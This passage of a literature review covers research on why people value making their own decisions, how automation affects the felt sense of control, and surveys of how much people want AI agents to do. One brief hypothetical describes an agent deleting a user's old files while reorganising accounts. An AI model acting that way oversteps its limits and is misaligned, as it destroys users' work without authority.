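People might want to keep a decision because they like having power over somebody else, don't want another person's choices to affect them, or want to carry out their own plan. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, call these motives power, independence and self-reliance. To separate them, they repeated the project experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of delegate.

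Some principals could hand the project to another person, as in Zurich. Others could hand it to a simple computer program, and nobody else was affected, so power and independence had no role. A third group could also hand it to a program, which then decided on behalf of a person who earned money from the project but had no say in it. These principals could have power over that person, but there was no human decision-maker for them to be independent of.

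The table gives the average value of the right to decide, in points, for the 274 principals in the analysis. Forty points were worth one euro in France.

| Who takes over the decision | Motives that could apply | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Power, independence, self-reliance | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A program, with no other person affected | Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| A program acting for a passive person | Power, self-reliance | 42.4 | 31.4 |

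Subtracting one row from another gives the value of a single motive. In France, the estimates were 5.9 points for power and −1.1 for independence, neither distinguishable from zero. In Japan, they were −9.5 and −12.1, but the evidence that these values were negative was weak. Only self-reliance had a clearly positive value in both countries, and no other motive had one in either.

The result suggests that people may want to keep a decision even when the alternative is a machine. But Ferreira and colleagues counted as self-reliance whatever value remained when no other person was involved. If the method overstated every value by 10 points, the extra 10 points would count as self-reliance, while the estimates for power and independence wouldn't change. Additional sessions suggested that a dislike of leaving things to chance didn't explain the result. Another experiment, by Neri and Rommeswinkel,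 found that independence did matter, but neither experiment found that power did.

*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) reports a simpler experiment with a different result for machines. The researchers first adjusted two lotteries until a participant liked them equally, so that choosing between them had no instrumental value. The participant then decided, at each of a series of prices, whether to make the choice personally or let a stranger make it. Some prices were negative, so the participant would receive a bonus for choosing.

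On average, the 1,422 online participants would pay 67 points, about 5% of the lottery's average value, to choose for themselves rather than let a stranger choose. When a coin toss replaced the stranger in a later session, the average fell to 33 points. Among participants whose earlier choices had been most consistent, it fell to 15, which could have been due to chance. These results suggest that a good part of the preference is a dislike of having another person decide.

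The results of the two experiments may differ because principals who handed over a project gave up a plan they had worked out, including how hard to try, while people facing two equally good lotteries had hardly any plan to give up. Someone who picks a coin toss may also feel that they made the decision themselves by choosing to leave it to chance.

An AI agent differs from a coin and from the simple program that set its effort at random, because it can explain why it prefers one hotel and try to persuade the traveller, and because a company has trained it. If people dislike being subject to somebody else's choices, they may object more to an agent than to a coin, particularly if they think of the company behind it. If they instead want to carry out their own plans, it shouldn't matter much what chooses in their place. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice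 Autonomy*, found a preference for choosing in all nine countries they studied, although its strength varied a great deal. Within countries, it was stronger among people who valued self-reliance and personal identity more. This fits self-reliance as a motive but doesn't prove it, because something else may influence both the values people profess and their choices.

### People who would rather not choose

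Not everyone wants to decide. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, 53.8% of participants would pay to make the choice themselves, giving up an average of 14% of the lottery's value. Another 27.1% would give up an average of 9% to avoid choosing, and 19.1% wouldn't pay either way. The overall average of 5% in favor of choosing therefore describes few participants well.

Some people may have wanted to avoid choosing because they like to leave a close call to chance. The experiment couldn't distinguish this from a dislike of deciding. People who said on standard questionnaires that they liked being in control, or felt in control of their lives, were not noticeably more willing to pay for the choice. A company that wants to know how often its agent should consult a user might therefore learn more by letting the user try different settings than by asking about their personality.

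For someone who dislikes deciding, *v* is negative. Suppose a traveller's involvement would improve a trip by 4 and take effort worth 3, and *v* is −2. The improvement alone would justify the effort, but the dislike reduces the benefit of taking part to 2, which is less than the effort. The traveller does better to let the agent decide and accept a slightly worse holiday.

That answer is less acceptable when the consequences fall on someone else. Bartling and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher in which participants could choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or pass the choice to someone with the same financial interests. Some participants passed it on even when the people who lost out could not punish them. Doing so gained them no money, so they probably wanted to avoid feeling responsible. In other experiments, people used an intermediary to shift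 the blame for a harmful decision.

A manager might let an AI agent handle redundancies for the same reason. The manager would avoid an unpleasant task, but the staff would lose the chance to put their case to someone who has to answer for the decision. Because the manager wants to get out of the task, a rule may be needed to keep them involved.

### Electricity contracts

Power companies already ask households to hand some control to a machine. Under a direct load control contract, a household receives money or a lower price for letting the company switch off its air conditioner or water heater when demand is too high. Participation is low, averaging 9.4% in a survey of 32 programmes cited in *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019). Households say they dislike outside control, but they also say they don't trust energy companies, so low participation alone can't show that they value control for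 its own sake.

Suppose an hour of cooling is worth $3 to a household and normally costs 75 cents. Under one contract, the power company switches the air conditioner off on one day in ten. Under another, the company raises the price to $3.35 on those days and lets the household decide. The household would then switch the air conditioner off itself, because $3.35 is more than the cooling is worth to it. The household gets the same cooling and the same bill under either contract, so if it still prefers the second, it must value making the decision.

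Korting tested this preference in a laboratory with a word-search game. Participants had 30 seconds to find words worth $1 each and could pay for another 30 seconds. In some rounds, they faced a known chance of not being allowed to buy the extra time. They stated the fixed fee they would pay to guarantee the extra time, and Korting compared it with the fee that would make sense if they cared only about the money.

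For the household in the example, the calculated fee is 97.5 cents per hour (0.9 × $0.75 + 0.1 × $3). Korting's participants offered 9% to 32% more than the calculated fee on average. A household that did the same would pay between $1.06 and $1.29 per hour to avoid outside control, so the company would have to offer it 9 to 31 cents per hour more than the value of the lost cooling.

The premium rose almost in proportion to both the stakes and the chance of losing control. It appeared even though no other person took over the decision, a situation closer to that of a household with an automated thermostat. But participants' explanations suggested they overestimated how useful it was to keep the option open. Some of the premium may therefore reflect a mistaken belief about *g*, which better information could correct.

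### Algorithms that people can adjust

Giving people a little control can make them more willing to accept automation. Korting cites work by Dietvorst and colleagues on people's reluctance to use algorithms they can't modify, even ones that forecast better than people do. They found that people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

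A small adjustment can't correct a large error, so the chance to improve the forecast probably doesn't explain all of this effect. Small adjustments also can't do much harm, and allowing them can improve forecasts overall because more people use the algorithm. Suppose people's own forecasts are wrong by an average of 20 points and an algorithm's by 10. If 40% of people use the algorithm when they can't change its forecasts, the average error is 16 points. If 70% use it when they can adjust each forecast by up to 2 points, the average error is at most 14.4 points, even if every adjustment makes the forecast worse.

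People also delegate more when they have more power to intervene. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants competing as sellers could use a self-learning algorithm to set their prices. Some could hand over pricing completely, and others received recommendations that they could override. Between 45% and 86% delegated, depending on the setting, and significantly more did so when they could override the algorithm. This doesn't show that they wanted control for its own sake, because they may have wanted the override to correct bad prices.

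AI travel agents could use the same idea. An agent might plan a complete trip and let the traveller swap one hotel or move one activity. This would give people who enjoy planning a part in it without requiring anything of those who don't.

### Paid experiments with AI delegates

People often make decisions themselves even when delegating to an AI would earn them more, but they do the same when they could delegate to another person. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ran two paid experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant could delegate separately to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

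If distrust of AI were the main problem, participants should have preferred the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf therefore suggest that people's apparent aversion to algorithms may largely be a general wish to decide for themselves. Their result also fits the finding that people will pay less to avoid a coin toss than to avoid a stranger's choice. But participants may not have believed that the agents' better record applied to the next decision, in which case overconfidence could explain some of their reluctance to delegate.

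*Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that people who preferred an AI that advised them in a negotiation valued remaining "in control", while those who preferred one that negotiated for them wanted to save mental effort. Many favoured the advisor even though letting the AI negotiate offered larger gains. The paper describes this as a control premium, an interpretation made after the results were known. An advisor also lets people reject a poor offer, so the preference combines *g* with *v*.

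Making a decision yourself can improve the result just because other people respond to who made it. In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), participants acting as lenders were more willing to delegate their decisions to an algorithm than to a person. But borrowers were less likely to repay a loan if the lender had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm, and explained that the lender had shown little effort or involvement. A lender who cared only about money would therefore have had a reason to stay involved, even if the algorithm chose borrowers equally well.

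None of these experiments with AI measures how much people value the right to decide as precisely as the Zurich experiment did. Researchers could repeat that experiment with a capable AI agent as the delegate, and compare it with a human delegate who had the same chance of success. If people required a higher success rate from the AI before handing over the project, the difference would show how much they minded a machine making the decision, regardless of how well they expected it to do.

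### Being heard without deciding

People can also want to express a view on a decision that somebody else will make. Psychologists call this "voice". It can improve the result, for example when a nurse tells a scheduling agent that two colleagues shouldn't share a night shift. But people seem to value it even when it can't change the decision.

In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, an experimenter set participants a work goal. Some could give their opinion before the goal was final, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the goal still thought it fairer than did those who had no chance to speak. Influence therefore explains only part of why people value having a say. They may also take being asked as a sign of respect.

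Feeling heard may even reduce people's wish to keep the right to decide. Buffat and colleagues had some participants in the project experiment act in pairs as a joint principal. Pairs who communicated well and were satisfied with how they decided put little value on the right to decide, while pairs in conflict valued it about twice as much as individuals did. The researchers sorted the pairs by how they had behaved and what they reported, so the cause could run the other way if people who care a great deal about control argue more.

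If giving their views makes people feel better about a decision they can't change, an organisation may invite comments as an easy substitute for giving them influence. Suppose a hospital's AI agent writes the monthly rota and invites every nurse to comment, but isn't allowed to change the rota in response. Some nurses may be glad to express their views anyway. But the hospital is misleading those who comment because they think the rota might change, or because they want someone to consider their situation. If a survey then finds that nurses consider the process fair, managers could use that to justify giving them no real say.

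AI makes this easier, because an agent can send a long, sympathetic reply to every complaint at almost no cost. An approval button that gives people formal but not real authority creates the same problem.

Asking for opinions and then ignoring them may also achieve little. Ferreira and colleagues cite an experiment by Corgnet and Hernán-González in which principals benefited from consulting their agents only if they then followed the agents' choice. The hospital could avoid misleading its nurses by telling them, before they comment, which parts of the rota are still open, and by publishing how often comments lead to a change. It could also let each nurse choose two shifts a month and leave the rest to the AI agent, which would give nurses real control over a small decision.

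## How automation changes the feeling of control

*Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel in control when they aren't. For example, a nurse who comments on a rota that nobody will change may feel that they helped to shape it. The paper also points out that people can fail to feel in control when they are a central cause of what happens.

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) separates two forms of it. The feeling of agency is a background sense of "I did that", which people have without thinking about it. The judgement of agency is a conclusion about who or what caused an event. Both differ from actual control, which is how much a person's choices affect what happens.

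If someone turns up a disconnected thermostat and the heating happens to come on a second later, they have the feeling of agency but no control. Once they learn that the thermostat was disconnected, they will judge that they didn't cause the warmth. An AI agent can produce the opposite combination. A traveller gives an agent a budget and a list of dislikes, and four hours later it books a hotel that fits both. The traveller's wishes largely determined the result, but the booking may not feel like something they did.

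Only actual control can raise *g*, the gain in the result. But *v*, the value a person puts on taking part, may depend partly on the feeling of control, so software could raise *v* without giving people more actual control.

### Intentional binding

Researchers can ask people how far they caused something, but their answer is a considered judgement. To measure the immediate feeling of agency, researchers use an illusion about time. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people pressed a button that caused a tone, the press and the tone seemed closer together than they were. When the movement was involuntary, they seemed further apart than they were. Haggard called the shortening "intentional binding", and many researchers treat a stronger effect as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

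*Beyond the "urge to move"* describes one method in which participants use a clock to report when they pressed the button or heard the tone. They do this for presses alone, tones alone and the two together. If someone reports the press 15 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) later and the tone 28 milliseconds earlier when the two occur together than when each occurs alone, the perceived interval has shrunk by 43 milliseconds.

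*Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) reports about the same effect for 19 people. A beep that came 250 milliseconds after they pressed a key seemed to come after 207 milliseconds, or after 141 when they tapped their own arm instead.

Participants can also just estimate the interval. This takes less time and lets them watch something other than a clock, so it suits experiments on automation.

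### Agency or causation

Binding may show only that people think one event caused another. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) cites an experiment in which binding appeared when the cause was mechanical, and others in which it didn't always differ between voluntary actions and passive movements. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants only watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a key, and the interval before the tone still seemed shorter.

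*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers the explanation that people perceive the time of any event imprecisely and, if they believe that one event caused another, adjust the perceived times towards the gap they expect between cause and effect. They do this whether or not they intended the first event. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* adds that the early experiments with involuntary movements used flawed methods, and that any effect of intention researchers have found has been small.

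If this objection is right, someone who presses "go" and watches a machine do the rest could show strong binding just because the press started the machine. The strength of the binding would then be poor evidence of how much that person had decided.

Woolford and Suzuki tested whether binding depends on who shares control. Participants used a motorised arm to move a cursor and press a virtual button, which sounded a tone up to 0.7 seconds later. They controlled the arm alone, with a computer or with another person. Binding didn't differ significantly across these conditions, and Woolford and Suzuki conclude that it mainly reflects how well people can predict the movement. But when two people shared control, those who reported more agency also showed stronger binding. Binding therefore seems somewhat related to the control people feel, and it is stronger evidence of that feeling when their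 own ratings agree with it.

### An aircraft task and a tracking task

Ratings and binding did agree in an early experiment on automation. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared on the route, the participant or the computer had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to carry it out. Each participant worked at four levels of automation.

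| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these steps | Person | Person | Person |
| Decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Decision and entry | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message reporting whether the new heading had worked appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the button press, and participants estimated the delay. Under full automation they pressed nothing, so a light and a sound marked the computer's command, and they estimated the delay from that point. After nine conflicts at each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

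Each increase in automation made the delay seem longer, which means weaker binding, and lowered participants' ratings of causation. Within participants, longer estimated delays went with lower causation ratings (average correlation −0.84), though each participant's correlation rests on only four points.

At the three lower levels, the participant pressed the same button with the same effect. Yet binding weakened when the computer chose the heading, and again when the computer entered it. This suggests that binding depends on taking part in the earlier steps, not only on the causal link between the press and its effect. But participants who had just chosen a heading had also been busier, and busy people may notice less of the time that passes. The differences also disappeared at the shortest delay, and the sample was small, with 13 people.

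Ueda and colleagues found a different pattern in two tracking experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a target that moved unpredictably from side to side, while the computer reduced their error by a set percentage. If a participant was 30 millimetres off, the cursor appeared about 20 millimetres off with 33% assistance and 3 millimetres off with 90%. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had over the cursor.

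Participants felt more in control with 33% assistance than with none. From 66% to 90%, their ratings of control didn't differ significantly from those for unaided tracking. Ratings were lower at 95% and lower still under full automation, where the joystick had no effect on the cursor. But participants' ratings of their own performance generally kept rising as assistance increased.

The aircraft and tracking tasks differ in ways that could explain the contrast. In the aircraft task, the computer took over whole steps, and participants could see which ones. In the tracking task, participants steered continuously at every level of help, and the cursor still moved much as they expected. They had trouble telling the computer's corrections from their own skill until the cursor became far more accurate than their own steering. The help also visibly improved their tracking, and people readily credit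 themselves with success. When the computer instead increased their error by 66%, they felt less in control.

Ueda and colleagues didn't tell participants about the help, which presumably made it easier to take the credit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers cite another experiment in which assistance increased felt control even when participants knew about it. In a mouse-pointing experiment that Coyle describes, participants also knew about the help. They kept their sense of agency when the help was mild but lost some of it when the help was stronger, even though the computer had correctly identified their target.

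The 90% figure may not apply to other tasks. Ueda and colleagues suggest that it could be higher for a ship such as a tanker, which responds so slowly that its operator can't easily predict the effect of each movement. An AI writing tool that tidies each sentence as someone types resembles the tracking task. An agent that writes a whole report and asks for approval is closer to the aircraft task when the person presses only the last button.

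### Giving a computer instructions

People mostly use an agent by telling it what to do. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on a very simple version of this.

In one experiment, with 35 people in the analysis, a key press caused a beep, a synthetic voice then called out a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants showed binding between the key press and the beep. The result for the interval between the beep and the voice was unclear, and the interval between the voice and the movement seemed longer than it was. Binding did not differ between participants choosing the direction with an arrow key and pressing the space bar to let the computer choose.

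The other experiment removed the beep and gave participants a goal. The 47 people in the analysis played a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose 10 points. They either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar to have the computer pick at random. The computer then spoke the direction, and the ghost moved. This time participants clearly showed binding between their key press and the spoken command, but not between the command and the ghost's movement. As before, choosing the direction made no difference.

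When Didion and colleagues later asked participants how far they had caused the ghost's movement, they mostly said they had caused it if they had chosen the direction. They mostly denied causing it if they had used the space bar, whether the ghost won or lost points. Their judgement was accurate, since the space bar made the ghost move but did not influence where it went.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over a computer's first action but not over the final outcome, and that they judge themselves to be the cause when their instruction is specific and the outcome is meaningful. The evidence that specificity matters is direct, because participants gave both specific and less specific instructions. There is weaker evidence for the role of meaning, because participants were asked whether they had caused the outcome only in the game, so their answers can't be compared with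 answers from a less meaningful task.

The results show that binding was weaker at the later stage, but for two reasons they don't establish that people felt no agency at all over the outcome. First, participants estimated only the time from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, not the time from their own key press to the movement. Second, Didion and colleagues adjusted the estimates for the length of the interval, which normally makes the average error zero. If some adjusted estimates then fall below zero, others have to fall above it.

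The pattern may have little to do with computers. Didion and colleagues based their design on an experiment by Pfister and others in which a leader's action prompted a follower to press a button. The leader showed binding for the follower's action but not for its result. Managers may feel similarly detached from the results of the instructions they give their staff.

### Risk-taking, reliability and robots

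A weaker sense of agency may also change how people behave. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) used a game in which each pump of a balloon adds to a payment that the player loses if the balloon bursts. On balloons that didn't burst, 55 players averaged 17.0 pumps when they pressed a key for each pump, and 14.8 when the computer pumped and they only decided when to stop.

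Taking less risk could lower a player's earnings. The balloons burst at a random point between the 2nd and 45th pump. If every point was equally likely, a player who always stopped at 15 would earn the value of 10.2 pumps per balloon on average, one who stopped at 17 would earn 10.8, and one who stopped at 22 would earn 11.5. Players with automatic pumping may also have stopped early because they could lose the balloon if they reacted too slowly.

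In Chen and Zhang's next experiment, the computer did all the pumping, and the conditions differed only in how much control players had over the start. Average felt control fell from 5.1 out of 7 when players could start with any key at any time to 3.8 when the balloon started by itself. Players also took slightly less risk at the higher levels of automation, although the condition with the freest start didn't differ significantly from the others. Statistical analysis suggested that felt control accounted for the link between automation and risk. But players gave their ratings after each balloon, so a larger balloon and higher earnings may have made them feel more in control.

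Chen and Zhang also varied how often a warning appeared about halfway to the bursting point. Players felt more in control and pumped further when warnings appeared on 80% of balloons instead of 20%. They also had a practical reason to continue, since they could estimate from a warning roughly how much more air the balloon could take.

*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) found the reverse with a different measure. The 34 participants had to steer away from a cloud of dots. Sometimes they chose the direction, and sometimes the computer did. Binding averaged 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 127 with the most reliable. It was also slightly stronger when the computer chose, though that difference was borderline.

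Vantrepotte and colleagues think people put more effort into a task when they can't rely on the system, and that binding reflects this effort. Chen and Zhang measured ratings and varied missed warnings, while Vantrepotte and colleagues measured binding and varied wrong choices, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Making an assistant less reliable could apparently strengthen binding, but participants found the reliable system more useful and more satisfying.

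With robots, a gain in performance can come at the cost of felt control. For *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people guide a robot arm to an object with a joystick. The arm moved in a direction that combined the person's command with the robot's own:

direction = *α* × robot's command + (1 − *α*) × person's command.

The robot's share of control, *α*, ranged from 0, where the person steered alone, to 1, where the robot set the direction. As *α* rose, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control. In the tracking experiments, the computer also combined its corrections with the person's input, but the cursor mostly seemed to follow the joystick. In this study, people knew about the help and could see the arm move in a direction they hadn't chosen. The larger the angle between the arm's direction and their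 own, the less control they tended to report. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, because in some trials with a lot of help the arm took a nearly ideal path and the person's rating still stayed above neutral. Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

People's feeling of control over a robot may depend more on who decides how it behaves than on whether it acts by itself. For *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and rate their sense of agency on a five-point scale. Compared with ratings for a robot they steered themselves, estimated ratings were 0.9 points lower for one they had taught by demonstration, 2.0 points lower for one that a hired operator steered, and 1.9 points lower for a fully autonomous one running the manufacturer's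 program.

The survey was small, and respondents did not use the robots. Users could also take over from the robot they had taught, which may have raised its rating. But the result suggests that an AI agent following a procedure its user wrote could feel more like an extension of the user than one following a procedure its vendor wrote, even if both worked unattended.

### Restoring the feeling without restoring control

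Engineers can preserve the feeling of agency by changing when help arrives. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* describes a braking experiment in which drivers performed better with slightly delayed assistance and reported about as much agency as without help. In a tapping task, assistance timed to match normal human reactions made people faster with no significant loss of agency, since it came when they would have acted themselves and so felt like their own action.

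Automating small movements can benefit the user. Someone with an artificial hand who wants to hold a cup has chosen the goal, and a hand that tightens its grip in time helps them achieve it. Limerick and colleagues cite work suggesting that when people control whether they reach a goal, control over the small movements no longer affects their sense of agency. By the same reasoning, a traveller who has chosen the destination may not mind leaving the choice of payment page to an agent.

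The feeling of control is misleading when a person cares about the decision itself. Toida discusses "forcing", in which a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels free to pick any. The spectator does choose the card, but under the magician's influence. Toida therefore separates three beliefs that people often hold together: that they made the decision, that they could have chosen otherwise, and that nobody guided them.

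An AI agent that draws up a shortlist of hotels could have a similar effect, even if nobody intends to deceive the traveller. If the traveller presses a button and sees the booking appear at once, the choice may feel entirely their own. A confirmation step or a livelier display could strengthen that feeling without giving the traveller any influence over the shortlist.

A developer can test whether users have actual control by changing what they ask for and checking whether the results change accordingly. For example, the developer could give the hotel agent the same trip with two different sets of preferences. If the agent ranks the same hotel first both times, even though another would suit one set better, the user's preferences have little influence, however satisfied people are with the process. In the experiments on control, the people who gave up earnings to keep a decision had a real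 one to make. A product that offers only the feeling of control gives such people less than they wanted, and they may object when they find out.

### What follows for responsibility

People's feelings of agency are a poor basis for deciding who is to blame. *It's Not My Fault* reports weaker binding when an action loses money. If binding reflects felt agency, people may feel less responsible for a bad outcome than for a good one even when they did the same thing.

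*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes a person's duties from their causal responsibility, meaning their actual influence on the outcome. Suppose a clerk has to approve 1,000 bookings made by an agent and changes ten of them. The clerk's duty covers all 1,000, but the other 990 would have turned out the same without the clerk.

Didion and colleagues argue that designers should make people stop and think about their responsibility, because people may not feel agency over what a computer does on their instructions. For example, before an agent emails 5,000 customers, it could ask the user who should receive the message and what would happen if the list were wrong. Answering might also improve the result by helping the user notice a mistake.

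But reflection leads to accurate judgements only if people know what they influenced. In the ghost game, they could easily tell who had chosen the direction. An agent may make 200 choices between an instruction and its result, and a user who sees only the result may take too much or too little blame. A record of who made each choice would help. Without one, a prompt to "take responsibility" could persuade users to accept blame for something they couldn't have prevented, like the operators in Elish's account of moral crumple zones.

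### From seconds to hours

These experiments are very different from the work people now give to AI agents. According to Limerick and colleagues, binding for a simple button press breaks down when the effect comes more than about 0.65 seconds later, although Berberian and colleagues found differences at 2.25 seconds. An agent that works for three hours takes 4,800 times as long as that. Limerick and colleagues suggest that binding may be less useful for long tasks, in which many actions combine to reach a goal. Researchers probably have to rely on judgements for such tasks.

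The tasks also differ. A participant in the ghost game had two options and saw the result at once. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people now delegate a much broader and more open-ended range of tasks, and asks whether agents use their authority as users expect. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a year of accounts may feel in control for two hours, then lose that feeling on discovering that the agent has deleted the old files. An experiment with a single button press and a fixed effect cannot reproduce this delayed loss of the feeling of control.

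A more relevant experiment would let people use a capable agent for an afternoon. Researchers could randomly assign some to give only a goal, some to choose between plans and some to approve each step. That evening, and again a week later, they could ask participants which parts of the result they had decided. They could then compare the answers with a log of what would have happened without them. For some participants, the agent could secretly follow the same plan whichever one they chose. If those participants felt as much in control as the others, people's reports of feeling in control couldn't show whether an agent had given them a real say.

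## How much involvement workers and users say they want

Two large surveys asked people how much of a task they want to leave to an AI agent, covering hundreds of tasks from recording payroll corrections to writing a packing list. Both also asked how much a person would need to contribute and treated the answers as preferences, although needing to take part is different from wanting to.

### Tasks workers would hand over

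*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Workers first described their jobs in a short spoken interview, then rated tasks they had done themselves. The survey covered 844 tasks that people can do on a computer, taken from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. For each task, workers said how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about their job if an AI could do it completely. They then said how much they wanted an AI to do it for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

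The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. A 3 meant that workers wanted a task automated "moderately", so they didn't necessarily oppose automating the other 53.9%. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less.

Workers who gave a rating of 3 or more could pick several reasons for it. The most common was freeing up time for higher-value work (69%), followed by the task being repetitive and the hope of better quality (47% each). Tax preparers wanted an AI to schedule appointments with clients, and payroll clerks wanted it to record corrections to people's pay. Editors didn't want it to write articles, and graphic designers didn't want it to create designs. In arts, design and media, the average rating was above 3 for only 17.1% of tasks. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but with "no content creation."

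Workers tended to want less automation of tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and of tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22), though both correlations were weak. In the interviews, 28% expressed fear or another negative feeling about using AI. Of these, 45% doubted that it was accurate or reliable, 23% feared that it would replace them, and 16% said it lacked human qualities. Doubts about accuracy concern *g*, the gain in the result from a person's involvement, and enjoyment is part of *v*, the value of taking part. Fear for one's job is separate from both, since a worker who finds a task dull and expects an agent to do it perfectly may still refuse to hand it over because they need the wages.

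The scores for individual tasks are less reliable than the overall figure. Shao and colleagues had 7,016 ratings before they dropped occupations with fewer than ten respondents, so each task had at most about eight ratings on average. They estimated that differences between tasks explained only 5% of the variation in ratings. With eight ratings per task, about 70% of the variation in the tasks' averages would then come from who happened to answer. The share explained by differences between tasks rose to 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but Shao and colleagues had chosen those tasks because the raters agreed and the average was far from the middle, and selecting tasks this way would raise the share anyway.

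### The Human Agency Scale

Shao and colleagues also created the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement.

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best |
| H3 | The agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task |
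| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement |

Workers chose a level of human involvement for each task, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks according to what AI could do at the time. The workers' most common answer was higher than the experts' for 47.5% of tasks, the same for 26.9%, and lower for about a quarter.

In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 more often than any other level. The experts put 16 occupations mainly at H1, including proofreaders, travel agents and computer programmers. The table shows some of the occupations where the two groups disagreed most.

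| Occupation | Workers' main level | Experts' main level |
|---|---|---|
| Financial examiners | H4 | H1 |
| Travel agents | H2 | H1 |
| Lawyers | H3 | H2 |
| Public relations specialists | H3 | H4 |
| Aerospace engineers | H3 | H5 |

Editors were the only workers who mainly chose H5. One editor said they would use AI only if forced to, and then only for basic grammar, checking every suggestion against their own knowledge. Tasks that workers rated H5 tended to involve a lot of communication with other people. Tasks that experts rated H5 also tended to require specialist knowledge.

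Neither group is an obvious authority on what a task requires. Nearly half of the experts were PhD students, who know AI well but may never have watched a financial examiner at work. The experts also often disagreed. Their agreement on the scale was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The workers knew their jobs but not necessarily what AI could do. Most came from survey or freelancing websites, and as a group they were younger than the overall workforce.

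### What people would delegate in everyday life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended these questions beyond paid work. Between April and July 2026, they asked 289 American adults about 45 scenarios in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings. For the main question, people imagined that an AI could do the task completely and said how much of it they would want the AI to do, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

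| Area of life | Average automation preference |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Averages don't show some sharp divisions in what people want. In personal finance, 17.0% wanted the AI to do everything and 18.7% wanted it to do nothing. In mental health, 31.8% wanted it to do nothing, compared with 10.4% in travel.

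Wheeler and colleagues then looked for what predicted these answers, controlling for the area of life, the scenario and people's backgrounds. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor, and each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with a preference for automation that was 0.47 points higher. The preference was 0.16 points higher among people who had already used AI for the task, and 0.07 points higher for each extra point of expected financial savings. It was 0.08 points lower for each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Concern about privacy did not predict the preference once the model included the other factors.

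Going from the lowest to the highest level of trust would therefore raise the preference by 1.9 points, while going from the least to the most worry about fulfilment would lower it by only 0.3. This six-to-one ratio is a poor measure of how much people care about *g* relative to *v*. The fulfilment question asked about a person's whole life, and someone can enjoy choosing a recipe without thinking that their life would be duller if an AI chose it. The model also included how far people wanted the AI to lead if it worked in a team with a person, which is almost the same question as how much of the task they wanted it to do. And because the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, general enthusiasm for AI could have raised both trust and preference.

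Wheeler and colleagues found respondents through their own contacts and a survey website. The sample was more familiar with AI than most people are. Everyone had used AI, more than half used a language model at least once a day, and 62% had a positive attitude to AI.

People who wanted the AI to do at least a little also described how it should work. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% included a request for help or advice, 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task, and 25.6% included both. One person wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person makes the important decisions.

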